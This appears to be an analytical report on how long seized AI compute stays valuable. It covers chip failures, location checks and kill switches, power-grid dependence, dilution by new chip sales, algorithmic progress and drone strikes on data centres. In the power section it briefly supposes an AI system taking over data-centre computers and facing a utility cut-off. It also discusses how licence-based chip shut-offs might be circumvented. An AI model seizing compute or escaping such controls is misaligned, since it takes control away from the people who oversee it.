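| 3% of chips fail each year | 97,000 | 94,100 | 91,300 |
| 9% of chips fail each year | 91,000 | 82,800 | 75,400 |
| 9% fail, counting only chips in servers where all eight still work | 47,000 | 22,100 | 10,400 |

The last row shows the value of a good technician. H100 servers usually hold eight chips, and at a 9 per cent failure rate the chance that all eight survive a year is 0.91 multiplied by itself eight times, or 47 per cent. Technicians who moved working chips out of broken servers could keep nearly 91,000 in complete sets. If nobody did this, fewer than half would be in complete sets after a year. (A server with seven good chips can still do plenty of useful work, so the bottom row exaggerates the loss.)

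So chip failures alone would not end an occupation within three years, even on the pessimistic assumption. Companies expect their machines to last longer than that. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its figure to five and a half. These are accounting estimates, which depend both on when a machine will break and on when a newer one would be more profitable.

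Equipment that many chips share is a bigger worry. One failed switch can disconnect a group of servers, and a leak or a broken pump can stop an entire liquid-cooled rack, which in Nvidia's newer systems holds 72 chips. The American Security Project warns that a cooling failure can cause cascading shutdowns and even destroy hardware. It also says that cooling controllers, power distribution units and fire suppression controls come from a few vendors.

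Many of the other parts come from China. According to the American Security Project, American technology companies regularly buy circuit boards and liquid-cooling equipment there, as well as optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back so that servers can communicate over fibre. A Chinese occupier could probably get replacements for these parts at home. An American government that nationalised the same site would have the staff and the passwords, but might have to buy some of the replacements from China, its main rival.

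Without spares or expert staff, the occupier would do better to run models than to train them. At Meta's failure rate, a training job using all 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. When a chip fails at a site that only runs models, only the copy of the model on that chip's server stops.

### Could the chips report their location or switch themselves off?

A chip's manufacturer might also interfere. Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate in December 2026 that he believed computers containing its chips were being smuggled past American export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The agency that enforces the controls has very limited resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, so lawmakers have proposed using the chips themselves to help verify their location.

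The most technical way to check a chip's location uses the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without getting hold of the key. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated this on H100s.

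Nvidia has adopted a version of the idea. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delays, and covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a tiny part of the world's stock. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), adds that Nvidia gave no starting date and that the tool is not a remote shut-off system.

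Congress may soon make some such check compulsory. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. By 8 December 2026 it was part of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The version that a House committee passed in March covers chips exported to foreign countries or moved within them. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism, according to the text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). The mechanism need not be electronic, since periodic inspections would count. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that a smuggler could move the chips before an expected inspection.

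The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's staff seem to have been more confident in private. Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said their reaction in technical talks was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster added that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

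Location checks would do little against an occupier who left the chips in place, because the checks detect whether a chip has moved. They would help mainly if the occupier took the chips away, and even then they would only show the owner that the chips were gone. The House version also leaves out chips that never leave the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is.

Stopping the occupier would require chips with a built-in way to disable them. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposes a chip that needs a signed licence for a limited amount of use and stops working properly unless someone renews it. Captured chips of this kind would work properly only until they used up the amount set by the licence issuer, even if the occupier cut the network cables. The Chip Security Act doesn't require such chips. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security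 Act*, which supports the bill, maintains that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring one.

Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It argues that any built-in means of disabling chips would eventually be useful to hackers and hostile states. Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying so, because foreign customers don't want chips that the United States can turn off, but many security researchers share this worry. They often cite the Clipper chip, an encryption device from the 1990s with built-in access for the American government. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use its encryption while blocking the government's access. An occupier with captured chips and plenty of time might likewise find a way around a licence check.

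A shut-off system would also make its signing keys a target for seizure. If one company's keys could renew or withhold licences for millions of chips, a government or group of insiders that took the keys could deny compute to rivals worldwide without entering a data centre.

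## How far does control depend on the power grid?

A holder with working chips and all the passwords still needs electricity. Grids store very little of it, so the data centre needs a continuous supply, usually over lines that another company owns.

### What a large site draws

The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon runs chips for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the site's computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with 946 at Colossus 2, a companion to the Memphis site that Anthropic rents, and 824 at OpenAI's site in Abilene. Cooling and other overheads add about 20 per cent at a hyperscaler's site, so New Carlisle needs roughly 1.2 gigawatts, while the city of San Diego uses 0.8 gigawatts on average. Epoch AI infers some of these figures from cooling equipment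 visible in satellite images, and expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,260 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts if they ran at full power at the same time, nearly as much as New York State uses at its peak. Actual consumption is lower. The market research firm Gartner expects AI servers to account for 31 per cent of the 565 terawatt-hours that data centres use worldwide in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That is an average of 20 gigawatts, excluding cooling.

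A training site's demand is steady from hour to hour but fluctuates from one millisecond to the next, because thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, report that one server's draw can change by thousands of watts within milliseconds, and that all the servers in a job change in step. If each of the 12,500 eight-chip servers in a 100,000-chip job dropped by 3 kilowatts at once, the site's demand would fall by nearly 40 megawatts, far faster than a power station could respond. On-site batteries or capacitors can absorb such swings, but someone has to install and tune them. Otherwise the swings can disturb other computers in the building, and even nearby hospitals and homes.

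### What batteries, diesel and gas can cover

Most data centres have an uninterruptible power supply, which switches the servers to batteries the instant the grid voltage drops. The batteries only bridge a brief disturbance or the time a generator needs to start, as NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the reliability rules for the continent's main grids.)

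Diesel generators can replace grid power for as long as fuel arrives, and operators commonly keep enough on site for one to three days. Resupplying a very large site would be hard. A generator burns about a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so a site drawing 1.2 gigawatts would burn about 7 million litres a day, or about 200 road tankers. Few holders could keep up those deliveries for long during a conflict, and many training sites don't have enough generators to cover their full load.

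On-site gas turbines can power a data centre continuously for years. But gas is too bulky to store much of it there, so whoever controls the pipeline can stop the turbines almost at once. The turbines also need new parts. Operators typically replace the hottest components after about 25,000 hours, roughly three years of continuous running.

### When data centres and the grid upset each other

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester on a power line in Northern Virginia failed and caused a short circuit. Equipment at both ends of the line disconnected it within a fraction of a second, as it should, and then automatically tried to reconnect it several times, but the fault was still there each time. Voltage in the surrounding area dipped six times in 82 seconds, never for longer than 66 milliseconds.

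Batteries could easily have covered all six dips. But many data centres in the area had control systems that moved the site to backup power if three dips came within a minute, and left it there until somebody switched it back by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid for hours. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all from data centres.

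Grid planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for the loss of so much demand. When demand drops abruptly, frequency and voltage rise, and a big enough rise can damage equipment or make more of it disconnect. In 2024 neither rose to a dangerous level. On 22 July 2026, another line failure in Northern Virginia caused data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts to disconnect from the grid. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, reports that the first disconnections raised the voltage, which caused a second wave. Its operators cut generation and restored the balance within nine minutes.

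NERC has so far required almost nothing of data centres themselves, because its mandatory standards don't yet apply to them. In May 2026 it sent grid companies an alert with seven "essential actions". NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) asks them to collect data on how each site reacts to disturbances, test new sites before they start, and set up direct communication with the people who run them. The companies had to report back by 3 August, but NERC could not penalise them for doing nothing. The alert was urgent because, as NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) warns, demand can drop or oscillate within seconds, which gives grid operators little chance to react.

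Binding rules are on the way. In July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, gave it until the end of the year to propose some, in *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026). The drafts NERC (2026) published in August cover connection studies, communication with grid operators and the coordination of protective equipment. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that they would apply to computing sites of 50 megawatts or more on high-voltage connections. NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). The first standards won't specify which voltage dips data centres must stay connected through. PJM expects those requirements in 2027.

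A new holder of several large sites would therefore need the grid operators' cooperation even if nobody tried to cut off its power. Operators have to know when a gigawatt of demand is about to start, stop or return, because careless reconnection could itself cause problems, according to NERC. A holder that started and stopped large training jobs without telling the operators might black out its own sites.

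### Transformers, water and repair crews

Electricity reaches a large site through a substation, where transformers weighing up to several hundred tonnes step the voltage down. Manufacturers build the largest ones to order. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk*, using data from 2023 and 2024, puts delivery times at more than four years in one passage and more than two in another. Newkirk and colleagues still describe multi-year backlogs for transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers. Two to four years is a reasonable range for planning. Gas turbines are even scarcer, with quoted waits of four to seven years depending on the model, although the fastest manufacturer offers delivery in three.

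Such delays restrict expansion much more than daily operation, because a transformer can last for decades. A holder who lost one might be able to replace it with one from a less important site, if the voltages matched. But if no spare were available, a single failure could cut power to part of a site for a long time.

Companies have so far got around the queues by renting gas turbines, using spare capacity on the grid and buying the output of old power stations. Epoch AI has argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, and the rapid growth of the largest sites supports this. But Newkirk and colleagues expect these shortcuts to run out as construction continues. Earlier builders would also have already used the easiest ones by the time a new holder needed them.

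Data centres cooled by evaporation also depend on a water supply. New Carlisle would need more than 40 million litres a day if it removed all its heat this way. Closed systems need far less water but use more electricity for fans and chillers, and a holder could not switch between them quickly. If an evaporative site lost its water, most of its chips would stop almost as surely as if it lost power.

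The grid also depends on control room staff, who decide which power stations run and which lines carry current, and on crews who repair the lines after storms. Gas and electricity supplies depend on each other too. In the Texas freeze of February 2021, emergency power cuts switched off gas wells and compressors, which left power stations short of fuel. Someone who captured a data centre and the power station next door would still rely on these people and supplies, unless the two could run on their own.

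### Leaving the grid

An off-grid site doesn't depend on a grid control room or have to wait for a grid connection. Newkirk and colleagues modelled several ways to power such a site across the continental United States. Their main example has 100,000 chips and a peak demand of about 131 megawatts. New Carlisle is more than nine times as large. The build times in the table below come from their study, and the last column is a rough estimate of how long each supply would last under an embargo or cut-off.

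| Source of power | Time to build | What it needs from outside | How long it would last without that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 2.5–5 years | Power stations, lines, operators and repair crews | No time at all |
| On-site gas turbines | 3–4 years | Gas and replacement parts | Minutes without gas, about three years without parts |
| Solar panels and batteries | 2 years | Occasional replacement parts | Several years |

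Solar power is expensive when it has to run a data centre day and night. One estimate for West Texas is $0.27 per kilowatt-hour, even with an efficient design that runs the whole site on direct current and so needs no inverters. A conventional design costs $0.33, while industrial users in Houston pay only $0.055 for grid power. The cost of solar depends mostly on the cloudiest few days of the year, because the panels and batteries must keep the site running through them. The estimated cost is $0.21 at a site in dry Colorado and $0.61 at one in foggy northern California, although both get the same annual sunshine. Gas can be much cheaper than solar at a large site, but not at a small one.

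Yet the study finds that a company should usually pay for solar because it arrives sooner. The researchers value H100 chips at their market rental price of $2.40 an hour, so leaving 100,000 of them idle for a year costs about $2.1 billion. Paying 20 cents more per kilowatt-hour for an average demand of 100 megawatts costs about $175 million a year, so a one-year delay costs as much as twelve years of the higher electricity price. Once the researchers count the cost of idle chips, solar with direct current is the cheapest choice in 85 per cent of locations, or about 55 per cent if developers can build gas plants in three years instead of four.

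The two-year figure is probably optimistic for a gigawatt site. The study assumes that developers can easily get the land, but even a 131-megawatt site needs hundreds or thousands of acres. Some of the protective equipment for such large direct-current systems is not yet on the market. The comparison with the grid is also uncertain, because it uses connection waits for new power stations as a proxy for those of data centres.

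A finished solar site would be worth more to a holder facing an embargo than the price of its electricity suggests, because it needs no fuel that outsiders could cut off and the model assumes that its panels last 25 years and its batteries 13. But an American holder might have trouble building a new site if China refused to supply it, since China dominates the manufacture of solar panels and of the batteries in the study.

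### Putting AI ahead of everyone else

Even a company with unlimited money would have to request a gigawatt from the grid and work within the rules for access. In June, FERC (2026) ordered six grid operators to reform how large users get access. PJM proposed studying requests from large users and new power stations together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators focused on users that can reduce their demand when supplies are tight or that bring their own generation.

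A government that commands the grid could change the rules to give data centres more electricity without taking much from other users. Data centres use about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). Gartner forecasts that data centres in the United States will use 204 terawatt-hours in 2026, or about 5 per cent of the country's electricity consumption. Cutting everyone else's use by about one-twentieth would free enough electricity to double the data centres' supply. Governments at war have imposed much harsher rationing.

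A government could also get equipment to AI sites sooner by giving them the next transformers to leave the factory and making housing estates and car plants wait. Transformers used to arrive in under a year, so much of today's wait is time spent behind other customers. The Foreign Policy Research Institute already recommends a mild version of this policy for America, in which the most important data centres would get priority for transformers and electricity.

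Rationing has limits that national totals don't show. A megawatt saved in Oregon is of little use in Indiana, because only weak links connect the western and eastern grids. Within a region, the lines into an area with many data centres may already be full, and new lines take years. Deep local cuts would probably provoke opposition from households and employers, and could cut power to the gas compressors and water pumps that the data centres need. A government also cannot requisition transformers from a factory in another country. The institute counts only two American plants that make large ones, and says China produces more than 70 per cent of the world's transformer steel.

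On balance, a government could ration electricity to run all the chips it already had and connect some new sites sooner than a company could. Scarce power would slow it down only if it tried to keep expanding for years.

### Who could cut off the power?

Outsiders have the most leverage over a holder who controls a site but not the country around it. The local utility or gas company could cut off a faction within minutes of deciding to, and diesel would power the site for a few days at most. An AI system that had taken over the computers would be in the same position. This leverage lasts until the holder controls the grid or the government, or for as long as the utility's managers and staff are willing to refuse. A solar-powered site would largely escape it, although people could still enter and disconnect the panels.

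A foreign occupier that also seized the surrounding grid would have to find fuel and willing crews for a whole region. That can be difficult even after capturing a power station. Russia captured Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March 2022, and the plant stopped supplying electricity to the grid that September. Because Taiwan depends on imported fuel, an occupier there would be vulnerable to a blockade unless it could protect shipments from the mainland.

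Foreign suppliers could do little to disrupt existing sites controlled by the American government. The United States produces more gas than it uses and has a major turbine manufacturer of its own. Refusing to sell it transformers or transformer steel would slow new construction once spare units ran out, perhaps after a year or two, until America built more factories. The Chinese government is even less exposed because its own industry makes most of this steel.

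## How fast does a captured stock of chips lose its importance?

A holder of captured chips can lose its position without being attacked, even if it has working chips, willing staff and secure power, because the rest of the world keeps buying chips. Deliveries have grown so fast that those from the past two years make up the large majority of the world's stock, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

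### The arithmetic of dilution

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 per cent interval from 2.7 to 4.1. Growth reached about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has been nearer 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI notes that they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

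These rates describe chip sales, but a holder's position depends on the total stock of chips. If sales grow at a constant rate for long enough, the stock grows at the same rate. When sales growth slows, the stock keeps growing faster than sales for a while. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, so 2.5 and 3.3 are reasonable low and high values for its annual growth factor in the near future.

Suppose a holder has a share *s* of the world's compute and all new chips go to others. If the world's stock multiplies by *g* each year, the holder's share after *t* years is *s* / *g*^*t*. At 3.3-fold growth, a holder who starts with half the world's compute has 15 per cent after one year and 5 per cent after two. At 2.5-fold growth, the share falls to 20 per cent and then 8 per cent.

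This assumes that the factories keep working and that the holder gets nothing from them. To relax both assumptions, count the world's stock on the day of the seizure as 1 and the holder's part of it as *s*. Let *A* be the new compute that arrives afterwards and *k* the fraction of it that the holder obtains. The holder's share is (*s* + *kA*) / (1 + *A*). At 3.3-fold growth, *A* is 2.3 in the first year. If world production falls to a tenth of that, *A* is 0.23, and a holder that started with half the stock and obtains no new compute still has 0.5 / 1.23, or 41 per cent.

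| What happens after the seizure of half the world's compute | Share after 1 and 2 years, 2.5-fold growth | Share after 1 and 2 years, 3.3-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| All new chips go to others | 20%, 8% | 15%, 5% |
| The same, and 9% of the holder's chips fail each year | 19%, 7% | 14%, 4% |
| The holder gets a fifth of the new chips | 32%, 25% | 29%, 23% |
| World production falls to a tenth of normal, and others get it all | 43%, 33% | 41%, 25% |
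| World production stops | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |

Chip failures barely affect how fast a captured stock loses its importance, even at the pessimistic rate of 9 per cent a year. The growth rate matters more, but much less than who receives the new chips and whether anyone is still making them. An invasion of Taiwan that stopped TSMC's fabs could move the world from the top row of the table to near the bottom, and the captured data centres would then stay important for years.

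Even if chip production stopped completely, the number of running chips would keep growing for a few months, because many chips are in warehouses or half-built clusters at any given time. Of the about 20 million H100-equivalents that buyers had acquired by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that only 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. A holder that seized half of the 16 million would have 8 million. Even with no new production, its share would fall to 40 per cent once others installed the 4 million still waiting.

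### Who could hold half?

Few parties besides the American government could seize close to half of the world's compute. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database hold an estimated 44 per cent of it, so an army would need to capture dozens of large sites, most of them in the United States.

If the United States seized the 72 per cent of the world's compute on its territory and suppliers then sold every new chip elsewhere, its share would fall to 29 per cent after one year and 12 per cent after two, assuming the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year. The decline would probably be slower than that. The United States has recently taken 78 per cent of new computing power, so other countries would have to install more than four times as much as they do now, and they don't have the data centres for it. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects Europe to have only about 2 gigawatts of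 AI data centres at the end of 2026, while the world had about 30 at the start of that year. Building more would take years, so many of the diverted chips would sit unused at first.

A single site captured by a militia or a faction would fall behind the largest sites at about the global pace. The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a site that was the world's largest when it was captured would have about 30 per cent of the record capacity a year later.

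A captured stock of chips could lose its importance faster than these figures suggest, because computing power measured in simple 8-bit operations understates how well new chips run AI agents. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. If newer hardware accounts for the difference, a stock that began with half the world's capacity for running agents would have 11 per cent of it a year later, rather than 19. But part of the difference may come from software that older chips could also use.

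On the other hand, growth may slow. Europe 2031 expects annual growth in the power capacity of AI data centres to fall from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because there won't be enough EUV machines. Chips would still improve, though. OpenAI's compute has quadrupled each year while its power capacity has tripled, which implies about a third more compute per watt each year. If that improvement continued, the world's compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year in 2031, and someone who held half of it would still have about 30 per cent after one year and 18 per cent after two. A share seized in 2031 would take roughly twice as long to halve as one seized today.

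### Putting the whole stock into one project

A holder's share of the world's compute is a misleading measure of its strength if the rest is divided among many others. A holder that put half the world's compute into one project would have five times as much as a lab with 10 per cent, roughly OpenAI's share at the end of 2025.

Suppose the holder starts with five times the lab's compute and receives no new chips. The lab would catch up in log 5 / log *g* years, where *g* is the factor by which its compute grows each year. If the lab grew with the market, that would take 16 months at 3.3-fold annual growth and 21 months at 2.5-fold. It would take 14 months if the lab quadrupled its compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025.

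The lead in research could be larger than fivefold. OpenAI uses about half its compute to serve users, so a holder that served nobody could have ten times as much compute as the lab for developing new models. The lab could also stop serving customers, but it would then lose the revenue it uses to buy chips.

But rivals can concentrate their compute too. Governments that had just watched someone seize half the world's compute would have a strong reason to pool the rest, and if they pooled all of it, they would match the holder on the first day. Even three labs with 10 per cent each could catch up in about seven months if they merged and their compute grew 2.5-fold a year. Compute is already becoming more concentrated in the market. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the rest, reaching 40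 per cent in two and a half years and about 80 per cent within five. A few years from now, a holder would gain less from pooling because its largest rivals would already have done much of it.

This also assumes that the rival's machines escaped the seizure. If the American government took every data centre in the country, OpenAI and Anthropic would have little left. The nearest competitor would then be China, with about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power. At 2.5-fold growth, China would need just over two years to catch up, if it could keep pace with the market at all while relying largely on its own chips.

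The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. A fivefold lead in compute therefore amounts to roughly a year of ordinary scaling, and it wouldn't make a model five times as good. The holder might also struggle to use all its chips in one training run, because they would be spread over dozens of sites. It could train at the largest site and use the others for experiments, generating training data and running copies of the finished model.

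### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power by improving the model's design, the training procedure and the data. Researchers usually call the combined effect algorithmic progress. Because of it, a holder can't keep a given level of AI to itself just by having more chips than anyone else.

Estimates of the speed vary enormously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study according to which the compute needed for equivalent performance falls two- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest of the main estimates. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a research group that campaigns to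 halt the development of superintelligent AI.)

MIRI took a series of capability levels, found the models that had reached each one with the least compute so far, and measured how quickly the compute needed fell. This method is very sensitive to individual models. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair gives an improvement of 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold, a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this absurd result as a warning. The high estimates also include models that learned from the output of larger ones, which makes them look as if they needed less compute than they did.

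The evidence supports about "several-fold a year" and not much more, but even that is fast enough to matter. If Epoch AI's best guess is right, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in a year, and thousands of organisations might then be able to rent enough. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that this also matters for governments that want to limit AI by limiting compute, because if algorithms keep improving, small unmonitored clusters will eventually be enough to train dangerous models.

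### Can a fixed stock benefit too?

The holder can also use better algorithms. If everyone's methods improve tenfold and the holder learns all of them, its models improve too, and a fivefold lead in chips stays fivefold. It could learn a lot from published papers and models, but the leading labs keep many of their methods secret, and a holder at odds with the rest of the world would have trouble hiring their staff.

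The benefit is clearest for running models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms alone cut the cost of a given level of performance about threefold a year. A site with 100,000 H100s that could run two million agents today might therefore run six million equally good ones a year from now. Its rivals would get the same improvement and also have 2.5 times as many chips as before, so they could run 7.5 times as many agents.

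For training, it is less clear that a holder with a fixed stock would see the usual rate of progress, because much of that progress may have depended on growing compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models with and without various innovations and measured how much compute each one saved. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. But the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had an advantage over the older LSTM design that grew with the size of the training run, from about sixfold at 10^15 operations to 26-fold at 30 times that scale.

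The researchers extrapolated to modern training runs and found that the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data together accounted for 88 per cent of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Much of what looked like steady progress from new ideas may therefore have come from two old ones that brought larger gains as companies bought more chips.

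*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates how much algorithmic efficiency would have improved without growth in compute. Efficiency improved 21,400-fold as training runs grew, but would have improved only 155-fold if the runs had stayed at 10^18 operations. It would have doubled every 13 months instead of every seven. Most of that slower progress would still have come from the switch to the Transformer, and whoever holds seized chips can't count on another invention like that during the year or two when the chips matter most.

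There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. The experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and the researchers extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times larger. The experiments also left out the later stages of training, which have produced much of the recent progress. Epoch AI suspects that better data explains a large part of the measured gains, and a holder of seized chips could use better data without any new chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also directly compared models with similar training budgets and found gains of 0.1 to 1.6 points a year on its capability scale. That range is too wide to give a reliable rate, but it suggests that models have kept improving at a fixed training budget.

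If algorithms work better at larger scale, the holder may even benefit at first. It could pool half the world's compute for larger training runs than anyone has attempted before, and some methods might only start to work well at that size. Forethought makes the more general point that nobody knows which improvements will become available at scales no one has reached. But rivals whose compute kept growing would reach the same scale within a couple of years and then pass it. The holder could keep its advantage only if its AI systems improved their own software much faster than human researchers have managed, which theorists call a software intelligence explosion.

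### Downloadable models

A holder that captured the best model as well as the chips would also see others catch up with the model itself. Downloadable models, a category that Chinese companies lead, usually trail the best private ones by some months:

| Evaluator | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general capability | About 8 months |
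| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking tasks | 6–7 months |

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, both test models themselves. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, suggests a plausible explanation for the disagreement between evaluators. It found that downloadable models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Their developers may have trained them on the public questions, deliberately or not, so the larger figure is probably closer to the real lag.

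A new model can match the leaders in one ranking and still lag in other skills. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a popular chatbot ranking in July 2026, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK and US government testers, found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest private models. It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 and a shorter one in 2026, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the general gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

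So anyone who captured the world's best model could expect others to be able to download an equally good one within four to ten months, if these developers kept working and publishing. But a rival with the same model and a fifth of the captor's compute could run only a fifth as many copies.

The seizure itself could also lengthen the lag. Developers can use a better model's answers to train another model with less compute, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI notes that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of a larger model's ability with 3 per cent of its training compute. Distillation may partly explain why downloadable models follow so closely behind. If the holder stopped selling access to its best model, competitors could no longer distil it and would have to make more of the progress on their own.

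## How long does destroying compute hold an opponent back?

Whoever seizes chips falls behind because everyone else keeps installing new ones. The seizer could try to prevent this by destroying its rivals' compute, and the rivals could try to destroy what it had seized. How much either side would gain depends on how fast the victim recovers. There was almost no evidence on this until 2026. Since March, Iranian drones have hit cloud data centres in the Gulf, and Russia and Ukraine have attacked each other's data centres.

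### Amazon in the Gulf

In early March 2026, days into the war between Iran and the United States, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a third data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. According to CBS News' *Amazon says drones hit 3 of its Middle East data centers*, the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and water from fire suppression caused more damage. Drones hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in April.

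Repairs have taken longer than Amazon first suggested. Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026) reports that on 30 April Amazon expected repairs to take several more months and suspended billing in the region. Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Stuck With Months of Repairs After Drone Strikes On Data Centers*, took this to mean nearly half a year in total. After half a year, Amazon was still replacing equipment and gave no completion date. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) describes the Bahrain operation as effectively offline.

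Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centres permanently destroyed some customer data. Amazon divides each region into "availability zones" of one or more data centres, so that customers who use several zones can survive the loss of one. In September it gave up on recovering anything stored only in one of its three UAE zones. It also admitted that the damage had spread across more zones than its services could withstand (Tangermann, 2026, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*).

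Most customers resumed work in other regions well before the buildings were repaired, by restoring backups or copying whatever data they could still reach. Amazon had plenty of capacity to offer them, since it planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026.

Six months is also a poor measure of how fast a determined owner could rebuild, because Amazon had little reason to rush new servers into buildings that Iran could hit again. As late as October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres would be targets if fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

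The war has so far changed how the Gulf states build data centres more than whether they build them. The UAE had planned to put 5 gigawatts of AI data centres on a single 26-square-kilometre campus. It will now probably spread most of them around the country and may put some underground, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The first phase, OpenAI's $30 billion Stargate site, should go ahead with added protection against air attack. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is progressing as planned.

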